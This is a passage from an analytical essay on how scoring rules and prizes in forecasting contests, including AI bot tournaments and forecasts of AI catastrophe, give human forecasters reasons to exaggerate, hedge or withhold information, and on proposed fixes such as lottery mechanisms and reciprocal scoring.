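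| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0 |

If this forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09, she can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10 and 90 percent. A forecast of 40 percent is certain to worsen it, because it scores at least 0.16 whatever happens. To protect her average, she should avoid the uncertain questions on which an organiser most needs help.

Summing Baseline scores removes the penalty for answering hard questions, because an honest and well-informed answer never has a negative expected score. But such an answer earns about 30 times as many expected points on a question with a true probability of 1 percent as on one at 40 percent, and may take less work. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, one of its main leaderboards still ranks people by the sum of their Baseline scores. The company wanted a score that users could reliably raise with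 time, effort and skill. The leaderboard therefore measures activity and choice of questions as well as accuracy.

Scoring forecasters against the crowd makes easy questions less valuable, since everyone does well on them. If the platform then averages these relative scores, forecasters have a reason to avoid questions where the crowd is already nearly right. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and a good forecaster knows it won't happen. Reporting zero beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, while Sempere and Lawsen put a good forecaster's usual margin at 0.05 or more. Answering the question would therefore lower her average, even though reducing an estimate of catastrophic risk from 5 percent to zero could matter a great deal to a government.

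Metaculus has a second leaderboard that averages Peer scores. The company first ranked people by a plain average, but the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now divides a person's total Peer score by their total coverage, or by 30 if their coverage is below 30. A question adds 1 to a person's coverage if they had a forecast in place the whole time it was open, and 0.5 if they had one for half that time.

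Under this rule, until she reaches 30, any question on which she expects to beat the crowd improves her rank. But once she is past 30 with an average of 20 points, a full-length question on which she expects only 5 will lower her average. Metaculus has acknowledged that averaging may discourage strategic forecasters from answering some questions, and has suggested letting people exclude a question before they make their first forecast on it.

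The tournament rules introduced in March 2024 avoid this problem by adding up Peer scores and counting unanswered questions as zero. A participant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that total, and a negative total earns nothing. Squaring encourages people to answer every question early, but it also gives them some reason to take risks, because good luck raises their prize by more than equally bad luck lowers it. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. Prizes reserved for the top places create a much stronger incentive to gamble.

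### What changes when the questions are about AI

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve Yes at any time, but usually resolve No only at the deadline. In Metaculus's example, ten five-year questions each have a 50 percent chance of resolving Yes this week. An optimist who reports 99 percent on all ten will probably have about five correct forecasts next week and no mistakes. The other five will count against her only after five years. Metaculus therefore counts questions that end early in the leaderboard for their original period. Anyone who judges AI forecasters by the questions settled so far needs a similar precaution, or people who expected rapid progress will look better than they should.

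A long deadline can also undermine a proper scoring rule, because forecasters may not care about points they will receive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell user on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over competition law within four years. He would earn many points if it did, he wrote, and by the time the question could resolve No he would probably have stopped caring. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10 percent chance of happening soon and will otherwise not happen before the deadline. If she cares half as much about points that arrive at the deadline, her best report under the Brier score is

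0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

If she doesn't care about them at all, it is 100 percent, and no adjustment for early endings changes this. Forecasters also have reason to doubt that their long-range answers will ever be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed, published 409 questions and scored 298 of them.

When few questions have been settled, luck has a large effect on the ranking. *Brier Score*, an article on the website Entropic Thoughts, estimates that a person whose long-run average is 0.21 could score 0.16 over 30 questions by chance. AI questions may provide even less information than the same number of unrelated questions, because one unexpectedly capable model can settle several of them at once. Metaculus can reduce the weight of closely related questions in a tournament, but someone has to notice that they are related and decide how much weight to give them.

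The wording of a question matters too, since the score rewards forecasters for predicting how the organiser will resolve it. Suppose a question asks whether a company will "suspend an AI model after a safety incident". A forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a serious case and a further 10 percent chance that a brief precautionary shutdown will meet the definition, so her honest forecast is 15 percent. A policymaker who reads that figure as the chance of a serious incident will overestimate it threefold. Clearer definitions reduce this gap, though organisers can't foresee every borderline case. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff had sole discretion to decide the correct answer, so a skilled forecaster also had to predict the staff's judgment.

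## Prizes for finishing first in forecasting contests

Many contests award points for forecasts and then reward whoever ranks highest. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, named its top 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. A forecaster who wants to outrank others can have a reason to misreport her beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. The evidence for this is mostly mathematical, with some accounts from basketball contests, and none of it comes from tests of prize rules on questions about AI risk.

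### How a rank-based prize rewards exaggeration

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, one question and one prize for the better score. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and expects her rival to report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.8. Reporting 0.95 raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to about 0.18 but makes her four times as likely to win the prize.

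A well-informed forecaster who reports honestly may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe an event with a true probability of 0.5. One forecaster reports 0.5, and two others report 0.9 and 0.1. One of those two will win whether or not the event happens. The best forecaster can compete only by reporting 0 or 1, which gives her an even chance of winning.

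Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Readers who take these reports at face value will think the forecasters overconfident, even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. Readers could correct for this if they knew how strongly the forecasters were competing, but few readers of a published forecast will know. If a contest on AI risk with a single prize produced forecasts of 1 percent and 90 percent, the prize might account for part of the disagreement.

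At least one winner has described deliberately departing from his honest forecasts to improve his chance of a prize. Each year Kaggle, a website for data science contests, asks entrants to estimate each team's probability of winning every possible pairing in the US college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, from his employer, Battelle. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, then simulated the contest 10,000 times to find the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that paid. In an interview reposted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he put his chance of a top-five finish at 15 percent with his honest forecasts and 25 percent with the optimised ones. The second figure covers two entries, which the rules allowed, so some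 of the gain may have come from the extra entry.

Landgraf was probably not the only entrant who did this. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341 in an earlier edition, advised future entrants to gamble more by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. Arfa noted that most of the top teams had done so. Most of the bottom teams had too, as one would expect if the adjustments mainly made scores more variable.

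### Luck at the top of the table

Even if everyone forecasts honestly, the winner may be a mediocre forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ran from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low, ranging from zero for the most accurate contestant to about 0.3 for the least accurate. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestant never won.

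This is surprising because the better forecaster usually wins a contest between two people. In the same model, someone with a typical error of 0.10 beats someone with an error of 0.15 about three times in four. But more rivals mean more chances for one of them to get lucky. Suppose all 100 questions have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and gets a total Brier penalty of exactly 25. A weaker one who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected penalty of 26, but gets less than 25 about one time in seven. Against 20 such rivals, the perfect forecaster loses to at least one about 95 percent of the time. The best forecasters can't benefit from such luck, because they all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

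The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 0.15, accurate contestants became the most likely winners, though less reliably than one might guess. Aldous also assumed that people's errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so fewer of them will get a lucky combination of answers. Superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years, which is much stronger evidence of skill than a single first place and would be hard to explain if the Good Judgment Project had selected them mainly by luck.

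### Choosing the winner by lottery

A contest is strictly incentive compatible if reporting her true belief gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, where the forecasts and outcomes fully decide the winner, can meet this standard. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and rivals' reports are fixed. A forecast can then put its author in only four positions: she always wins, never wins, wins only on yes, or wins only on no. But she can choose among infinitely many forecasts, so some of them must put her in the same position. If she believes one of these, she can report another without lowering her chance of winning. More questions create more positions, but the number is still finite, so the same argument applies.

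Some deterministic contests don't reward lying, which is consistent with the theorem. For example, if an organiser always gave the prize to the same person, forecasters would have no reason to lie, but they would also have no reason to be accurate.

The theorem doesn't apply to a lottery, because a small change in a forecast can then make a small change in the chance of winning. Let each person's score be 1 minus the Brier penalty, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Witkowski and colleagues show that if each person's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of all the scores, a forecaster can gain by misreporting her belief. Suppose she believes the probability of an event is 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she wins with any score above zero. She can therefore report a higher probability, which improves her score if the event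 happens, without hurting her chance of winning if it doesn't. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises her overall chance of winning from 71 to 74 percent.

Subtraction works where division fails. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, builds on a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. It starts everyone at an equal chance of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters, and adjusts this for relative performance:

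chance of winning = (1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster's chance of winning can't fall below zero, because two scores never differ by more than 1. The chances add up to 1, because each score adds to one forecaster's chance and subtracts the same total from the chances of the other *n* − 1. A forecaster's report affects only her own score, and since that score is proper, reporting honestly gives her the best chance of winning.

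In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival at 0.9 now has these chances:

| Her report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 |

Exaggerating now lowers her chance of winning by about one percentage point. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* in a contest with *n* entrants lowers their chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)²/*n*, so the penalty shrinks as more people enter. With 100 entrants and a $10,000 prize, the same exaggeration would cost her $2.25 on average.

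ELF also needs a score with a fixed maximum and minimum. This rules out the log score, which is more sensitive to rare events, unless the organiser limits how extreme a forecast can be.

ELF extends to many questions in two ways. In one, the organiser averages each person's chances over all the questions and holds a single draw. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the questions are closely related, but nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2 percent of the time. In the other, I-ELF, the organiser holds a separate draw for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win if the outcomes are independent. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters think that learning about one question wouldn't change their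 forecasts for the others. AI questions are often related, so they don't fit that condition well.

I-ELF may also need a great many questions to identify a good forecaster. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and the other 99 are always completely wrong. On each question, the perfect forecaster has a 2 percent chance of winning the draw for a point, and each of the others has just under 1 percent. After 200 questions she can expect four points, but about five of the others will probably have five or more. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with *n* forecasters, the number of questions I-ELF needs grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, whereas an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about log *n*. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants to be 95 percent sure of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. The paper's formulas guarantee this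 after about 444,000 questions under I-ELF and about 1,500 in the ordinary contest, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that adds less randomness and favours high total scores much more strongly. It guarantees only that forecasters do best by reporting something close to their beliefs, but the number of questions needed grows no faster than in an ordinary contest.

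Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used either lottery, and think the randomness is an important reason. An organiser might have to tell the most accurate entrant that someone else had won the draw. Their own deterministic method scores each person against a weighted combination of the other participants' forecasts, with more weight on people whose forecasts fitted the outcomes of other questions. If an event with a true probability of 5 percent happens, a forecaster who said 6 percent no longer gets a terrible score. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

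Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a deterministic contest can make honest forecasting a best response to honest rivals if it scores people against the true probabilities. They have no such proof for WOMAC, which can only estimate those probabilities. It is also unclear how WOMAC would score someone with unique information, since it compares her forecasts with a set that excludes her own. A researcher who rightly expected a jump in AI capability that nobody else foresaw might score badly.

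### Do many questions solve the problem?

When the highest total score wins, as is usual, honest forecasting may not be the best way to win, however many questions there are. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) showed this mathematically in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers often assume that with enough questions luck averages out and honesty becomes the best strategy.

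In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and always report 50 percent. To have the best chance of finishing first, she should *hedge*, or move her forecasts towards theirs. If one answer to each question has a 90 percent chance, she does better to report 70 percent. Her rivals' average Brier penalty is 0.25. If she reports 90 percent, she beats them only if the less likely answer proves correct on fewer than 30 percent of the questions. If she reports 70 percent, that limit rises to 40 percent. Hedging worsens her expected score but makes her more likely to win.

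How much she gains depends on how far ahead she was. The table gives her chance of winning if all her rivals report 50 percent:

| Her belief in the likelier answer | Questions | Chance if honest | Chance if she hedges halfway to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 100 | 82 percent | 94 percent |
| 60 percent | 1,000 | 99.9 percent | above 99.99 percent |
| 90 percent | 32 | 99.9 percent | above 99.99 percent |

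With more questions, a forecaster gains almost nothing by being dishonest, although honesty is still not the best strategy. A forecaster who cared even slightly about her accuracy record would probably be honest in the last two cases, but one who cared only about winning would still submit forecasts 20 percentage points away from her beliefs in the last case.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will report close to their beliefs if each thinks the contest is fairly even and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. A small gain in score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so the reports that give the best expected score are close to those that give the best chance of winning. Adding questions helps at first, but eventually the extra questions make it clear who is better, and the contest is no longer even.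 With more than two strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues expect this to be usual in real contests, though they haven't proved it.

Leaderboards can make matters worse, because contestants can use them to decide whether to protect a lead or gamble. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less information on them during a contest.

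Adding questions to a tournament does less to reduce the incentive to exaggerate when the questions are related. If 50 AI questions all depend on one model's release, the tournament may work more like one with a single question, where that incentive is strongest.

### When a simple average survives the gaming

An organiser who wants a good group forecast may not mind if individuals exaggerate. Suppose 50 people all believe that an AI system has a 30 percent chance of passing a test this year, and one prize goes to the best forecast, with ties broken at random. If 15 of them report 100 percent and the other 35 report zero, each has a 2 percent chance of winning, and nobody can improve on that by changing their report. Anyone who honestly reported 30 percent would always lose, because some of the others would have given the actual outcome a 100 percent chance. Nobody reports their actual belief,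 but the average forecast is still exactly 30 percent. The median is zero, so an organiser who published it would report that the group thought success impossible.

In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer show that the average forecast can become more accurate when forecasters adjust their answers to win. In their contest, forecasters predict a number, such as next year's economic growth, and whoever comes closest wins the prize. Each forecaster has some information that everyone shares and some that is private. Honest forecasts all draw on the shared information, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Competitors want to be close to the answer when few others are, so they rely more on their private information, and their errors cancel out in a large crowd.

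Competing for the prize makes individual forecasts less accurate. If the shared information is worth two observations and each person's private information is worth one, competitors would ignore the shared information completely, according to the formulas in a 2011 presentation of the work. The squared error of the crowd's average would fall by 18 percent, while a typical individual's would rise by 50 percent. An organiser could not then use the same contest to find experts whose individual forecasts can be trusted.

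Witkowski and colleagues accept the result for simple averages but doubt that it matters much in practice. They write that more advanced ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports. The argument for tolerating exaggeration is therefore strongest when an organiser wants one number from a large crowd and will use only the simple average.

### Sharing the prize money

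Splitting the prize among many people weakens the incentive to gamble. The ELF formula can do this without a lottery if the organiser treats each person's chance of winning as a share of the money. Honest forecasts should then earn people the highest expected payment. But nobody can receive more than twice an equal share, so the best of 100 forecasters could earn at most $200 from a pool of $10,000.

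Metaculus rejected prizes proportional to each person's total score because they spread the money too thinly to reward excellence, Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring*. The formula then in use concentrated the money too much, and in some tournaments a single person had won more than 90 percent of the pool. As a compromise, Metaculus made prizes proportional to the square of each person's total score. When it recalculated past tournaments under the new rule, the best forecaster's average share fell from 41 to 21 percent, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61 to 73 percent.

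Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters and a pool of $1,000. The last column is Metaculus' rule, and the other two show what the same scores would earn under simpler ones:

| Forecaster | Total score | Winner takes all | Proportional | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1,200 | $1,000 | $571 | $762 |
| Excellent, joined halfway | 600 | $0 | $286 | $190 |
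| Good | 300 | $0 | $143 | $48 |
| Bad | −600 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Very bad | −1,500 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Squaring total scores rewards risk less as a tournament adds questions. The expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. If a forecaster expects 10 points per question with a standard deviation of 50, the variance makes up about 71 percent of the expected square after 10 independent questions, but only 8 percent after 300. Forecasters near the bottom have a stronger incentive to gamble, because further losses can't reduce their prize once their total is negative. Metaculus stopped paying prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, which gives someone on course for $40 another reason to gamble.

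### Keeping information from rivals

A contest can make forecasters report honestly and still discourage them from explaining their forecasts. Under the ELF formula, a forecaster's chance of winning falls as the average score of the others rises. If she publishes something that raises every rival's score by 0.05 in a field of *n* forecasters, her chance falls by 0.05/*n*. The loss is small in a big field, but sharing brings her no offsetting gain. When only the highest scorer wins a prize, helping one close rival can cost her all of it. Paying each forecaster by her own Brier score would not have this effect, because her payment would not depend on how others did.

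The incentive to withhold information matters in forecasting AI risk, where a person's reasons can be more useful than their probability estimate. An engineer who knows why a safety test is unreliable could improve everyone's forecasts by saying so, but would lose an advantage in the contest. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Metaculus forecaster who commented less after noticing this incentive.

Lichtendahl and Winkler propose joint scoring rules, modelled on partners who share a business, to make forecasters cooperate. Organisers can also pay for explanations separately. In a policy forecasting challenge that the research institute RAND ran with Metaculus, university students could win $200 for each comment that identified what would drive an outcome and how it should change the forecast, up to $1,600 per person. The most successful student wrote 13 winning comments. Such a prize works only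 if it exceeds what the forecaster expects to lose by helping rivals. Someone must also judge which comments are useful.

### Tournaments with AI entrants

Developers can now win prizes in forecasting contests for AI bots, which offer a total of $175,000 a year according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The main tournament has a $50,000 prize pool and runs three times a year, while a smaller one has a $1,000 pool and runs every two weeks. The questions cover politics, business and science as well as AI, and few are about catastrophic risks.

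The rules address several of the problems above. In the spring 2026 edition of its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus banned human involvement in the forecasts and let each developer win prizes with only one bot. The second rule stops developers from entering two bots that gamble in opposite directions. Bots had to post their reasoning with every forecast, and developers had to share their code or a description of how the bot worked. Metaculus announced that developers in the summer 2026 tournament would also have to complete a survey about each bot's design to receive a prize. These rules make sharing mandatory, but a developer can describe a bot without revealing what makes it good. The spring winner published an overview but not its code, and the highest-placed bot with public code came 11th.

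In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and Metaculus (2026) ranked them by total score. Two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but placed 21st and 41st because they had answered far fewer questions. The winner averaged 18.9 points per question (95 percent confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the tenth-placed bot averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). Almost 300 questions were too few to show with confidence which of the top ten was best, much as Aldous's simulations would suggest. The two-week tournaments have only about 60 questions each, so luck must play a larger part in them.

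Ten experienced human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the bots' questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Nine of the ten had higher totals than every bot. But when Metaculus combined each side's forecasts, the human team was ahead by only 1.25 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the human lead had been 20 points. The bots ran on models such as GPT-5.1, and newer models have since overtaken these, so the remaining gap may already have closed.

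Bots can also enter some contests designed for people. The blog Astral Codex Ten invited them to its 2026 contest, which included questions about AI and had a $10,000 prize pool. According to the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), only the forecasts standing on 17 January counted towards the prizes, so nobody who fell behind later could switch to riskier forecasts to catch up. The Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's most popular tournament for people, lets bots take part but not win money.

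Ranks in these mixed contests are easy to misread. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the company's own bots ranked 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, ahead of about 97 percent of the 1,130 human entrants. Most of them answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

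## Rewarding forecasts of AI catastrophe that cannot be checked in time

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to pay the forecaster. A promise to reward accuracy can therefore encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and an organiser promises to pay her by Brier score once the answer is known. She can collect only if humanity survives. If she reports *r*, she loses *r*² if humanity survives and has no payment to lose if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.9 × *r*². Her best report is therefore zero, whatever she believes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 reward schemes for answers that nobody can verify, makes the same point about a worker who must estimate the chance that her employer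 will go bankrupt before payday.

Scoring only a sample of forecasts doesn't help with extinction questions, because there will be someone to score them only if extinction doesn't happen. On ordinary questions, an organiser can score a random tenth of the answers and honest forecasts will still have the best expected score, because every expected penalty shrinks in proportion.

Researchers have therefore proposed scoring people against one another. We can compare the proposals by supposing that our forecaster faces a panel of 100 people. She expects 90 of them to say 1 percent and 10 to say 30 percent, so she expects a median of 1 percent and an average of 3.9 percent.

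### Predicting another group's median

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a computer game from 2004 in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if they chose the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. The game therefore collects only knowledge that both players share.

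Reciprocal scoring is choosier about whom people have to match. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate groups, and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median:

penalty = (own report − other group's median)².

A forecaster scores best by reporting what she expects the other median to be. In our example that is 1 percent, and reporting her honest forecast of 10 percent would bring a penalty of 0.0081.

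The scheme can still draw out honest answers if forecasters trust one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully, the way to predict its answer is to do the same.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can also converge on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two outcomes are no longer stable if one forecaster always does the serious modelling, the others know it,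 and everyone believes that such work leads to the same number.

Their mathematical model also allows for forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake. Such a person reports a weighted average of her belief and the answer she expects from others. As Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write it,

report = [*α* × own belief + *π* × expected answer of others] / (*α* + *π*),

where *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize for matching. If the two are equal, our forecaster reports 5.5 percent. If the prize matters nine times as much, she reports 1.9 percent. A larger prize buys more effort in this model, but it also pulls a dissenter further from her belief.

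Honesty is the best strategy in the model because each forecaster expects the others' average to equal her own belief. Everyone receives one independent, unbiased clue about the truth, so each person's clue is also the best guide to what the others have seen. Our forecaster, however, expects the panel's average to be lower than her own estimate of 10 percent. If she thought the panel knew more than she did, she would already have lowered that estimate, so she must think the panel is biased or lacks something she knows.

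Karger, Monrad and colleagues recognise both dangers. They rely on forecasters with proven records to counter bias, and on large teams that share what they find to counter missing information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But each person's chance of finding an unpublished test result inside an AI company might be only 1 percent, and then the whole team would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Even if one person found it, the team's median would move only if that person convinced many others.

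Organisers can keep team membership anonymous, or use more than two teams, to discourage friends on different teams from agreeing on their answers in advance. Published results are harder to deal with. Once a well-known panel's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is public, members of the next panel can expect one another to start from it, so repeating it becomes a safe way to score well.

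### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, tries to reward people who disagree with the majority. The organiser asks each participant for a simple answer and works out how someone who gives that answer should expect others to respond. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to compare this implied forecast with the answer of another randomly chosen participant.

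Take the question "Is the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at least 5 percent?" Suppose the organiser thinks that people who honestly answer yes expect 40 percent of others to say yes, while people who honestly answer no expect 15 percent. A yes then counts as a forecast of 40 percent, and a no as a forecast of 15 percent. The table shows the expected Brier penalties:

| Share of others she expects to say yes | Penalty if she says yes | Penalty if she says no |
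|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 10 percent | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If the organiser's assumptions are right, someone who believes the answer is yes should say yes, even though she expects to be in the minority. But our forecaster expects only ten of the 100 panellists to say yes, so she does better to say no. Answering honestly would be her better choice only if she expected more than 27.5 percent of them to agree with her.

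Peer prediction therefore works only if participants start from the same beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and expect others to be honest. The organiser also has to know those starting beliefs. Participants can lower their penalties by all answering no, whatever they believe. Each then has a penalty of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 if everyone is honest and 20 percent say yes.

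People do find such shortcuts. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version many times. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. The flat fee had an advantage in this test because telling the truth took no effort, whereas a serious forecast of AI risk takes hours of reading.

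The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, removes the need to know people's starting beliefs. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The score has two parts. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / typical predicted share),

where the typical prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part rewards good predictions. If a share *a* of people say yes and she predicted *y*, it is

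prediction score = *a* ln(*y*/*a*) + (1 − *a*) ln[(1 − *y*)/(1 − *a*)],

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Her best prediction is the share she really expects.

Our forecaster expects 10 percent of the panel to say yes. If she thinks people typically predict 6 percent, a yes scores ln(10/6), or 0.51, and a no scores −0.04, so she should say yes even though she expects nine in ten panelists to disagree. If she thinks they typically predict 15 percent, a yes scores −0.41 and a no scores 0.06, so she should hide her view and say no.

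The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so that those who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found some sign of this in the 2022 AI forecasting tournament, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. But if a minority is so visible that everybody overestimates its size, the truth serum will penalize its members for answering honestly.

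It also needs shared starting beliefs, honest answers from others and a large panel. It accepts only answers in categories, so our forecaster can say "at least 5 percent" but not "10 percent". Finer categories require more people, because the organiser has to measure how common each answer is.

Here is what each scheme pays her to report, given that she believes 10 percent:

| Reward | Her best report |
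|---|---|
| Brier score, payable only if humanity survives | 0 percent |
| Closeness to the panel's median (reciprocal scoring) | 1 percent |
| The same, if she cares equally about the truth | 5.5 percent |
| Closeness to the panel's average | 3.9 percent |
| Peer prediction | No, below 5 percent |
| Bayesian truth serum | Yes, if she thinks people underestimate how many will say so |
| Flat fee | Any answer pays the same, including 10 percent |

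The flat fee is the only reward that never penalizes a forecaster for reporting what she believes, but it gives her no reason to spend a week on the question.

Few people could work out these incentives from the formulas. Most tests of the truth serum have instead told participants that honest answers would earn them more, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77 percent when it was hypothetical. Another group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty would earn them more, said 47 percent. That promise is true only if everyone else answers honestly and the other assumptions hold, so an organiser who made it to our forecaster might be misleading her. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of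 these schemes in practice.

### Does reciprocal scoring make people more accurate?

The main test of reciprocal scoring comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues. In June 2021, online participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, in three randomly assigned groups. Everyone received $5, and each group had five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, in another to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people drawn at random. Errors in the table are in standard deviations, with the control group's average set at zero, and lower is better:

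| Who won the prizes | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |

Both rewards made people more accurate than the random draw did, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. On a secondary measure, people whose prizes depended on outcomes did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group. That measure is hard to interpret because it can penalize people for showing their uncertainty. Participants gave five numbers per question, from a low estimate to a high one, and the measure added up the squared distance of each from the truth. If the true temperature was 75 degrees, an honest range of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 would have an error of 1,125, while writing 80 five times would have an error of only 125.

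For AI catastrophe, the greater difficulty is that the participants were ordinary members of the public predicting a panel they had good reason to think better informed. Lehmann points out that the panel then serves as a stand-in for the truth, unlike when two equally skilled groups predict each other. Participants also had little reason to suspect the superforecasters of bias about next month's oil price, so few would have been in our forecaster's position. The experiment shows that the reward can produce effort when people trust the panel, but it did not test what happens when they think the panel is wrong.

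In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each predicted how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect deaths from Covid-19 in the US. The teams produced similar medians, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they were rewarded for agreeing. An experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, is closer to catastrophic risk because it concerned low-probability events. In it, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

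### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to AI catastrophe ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

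The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and wrote down their reasons.

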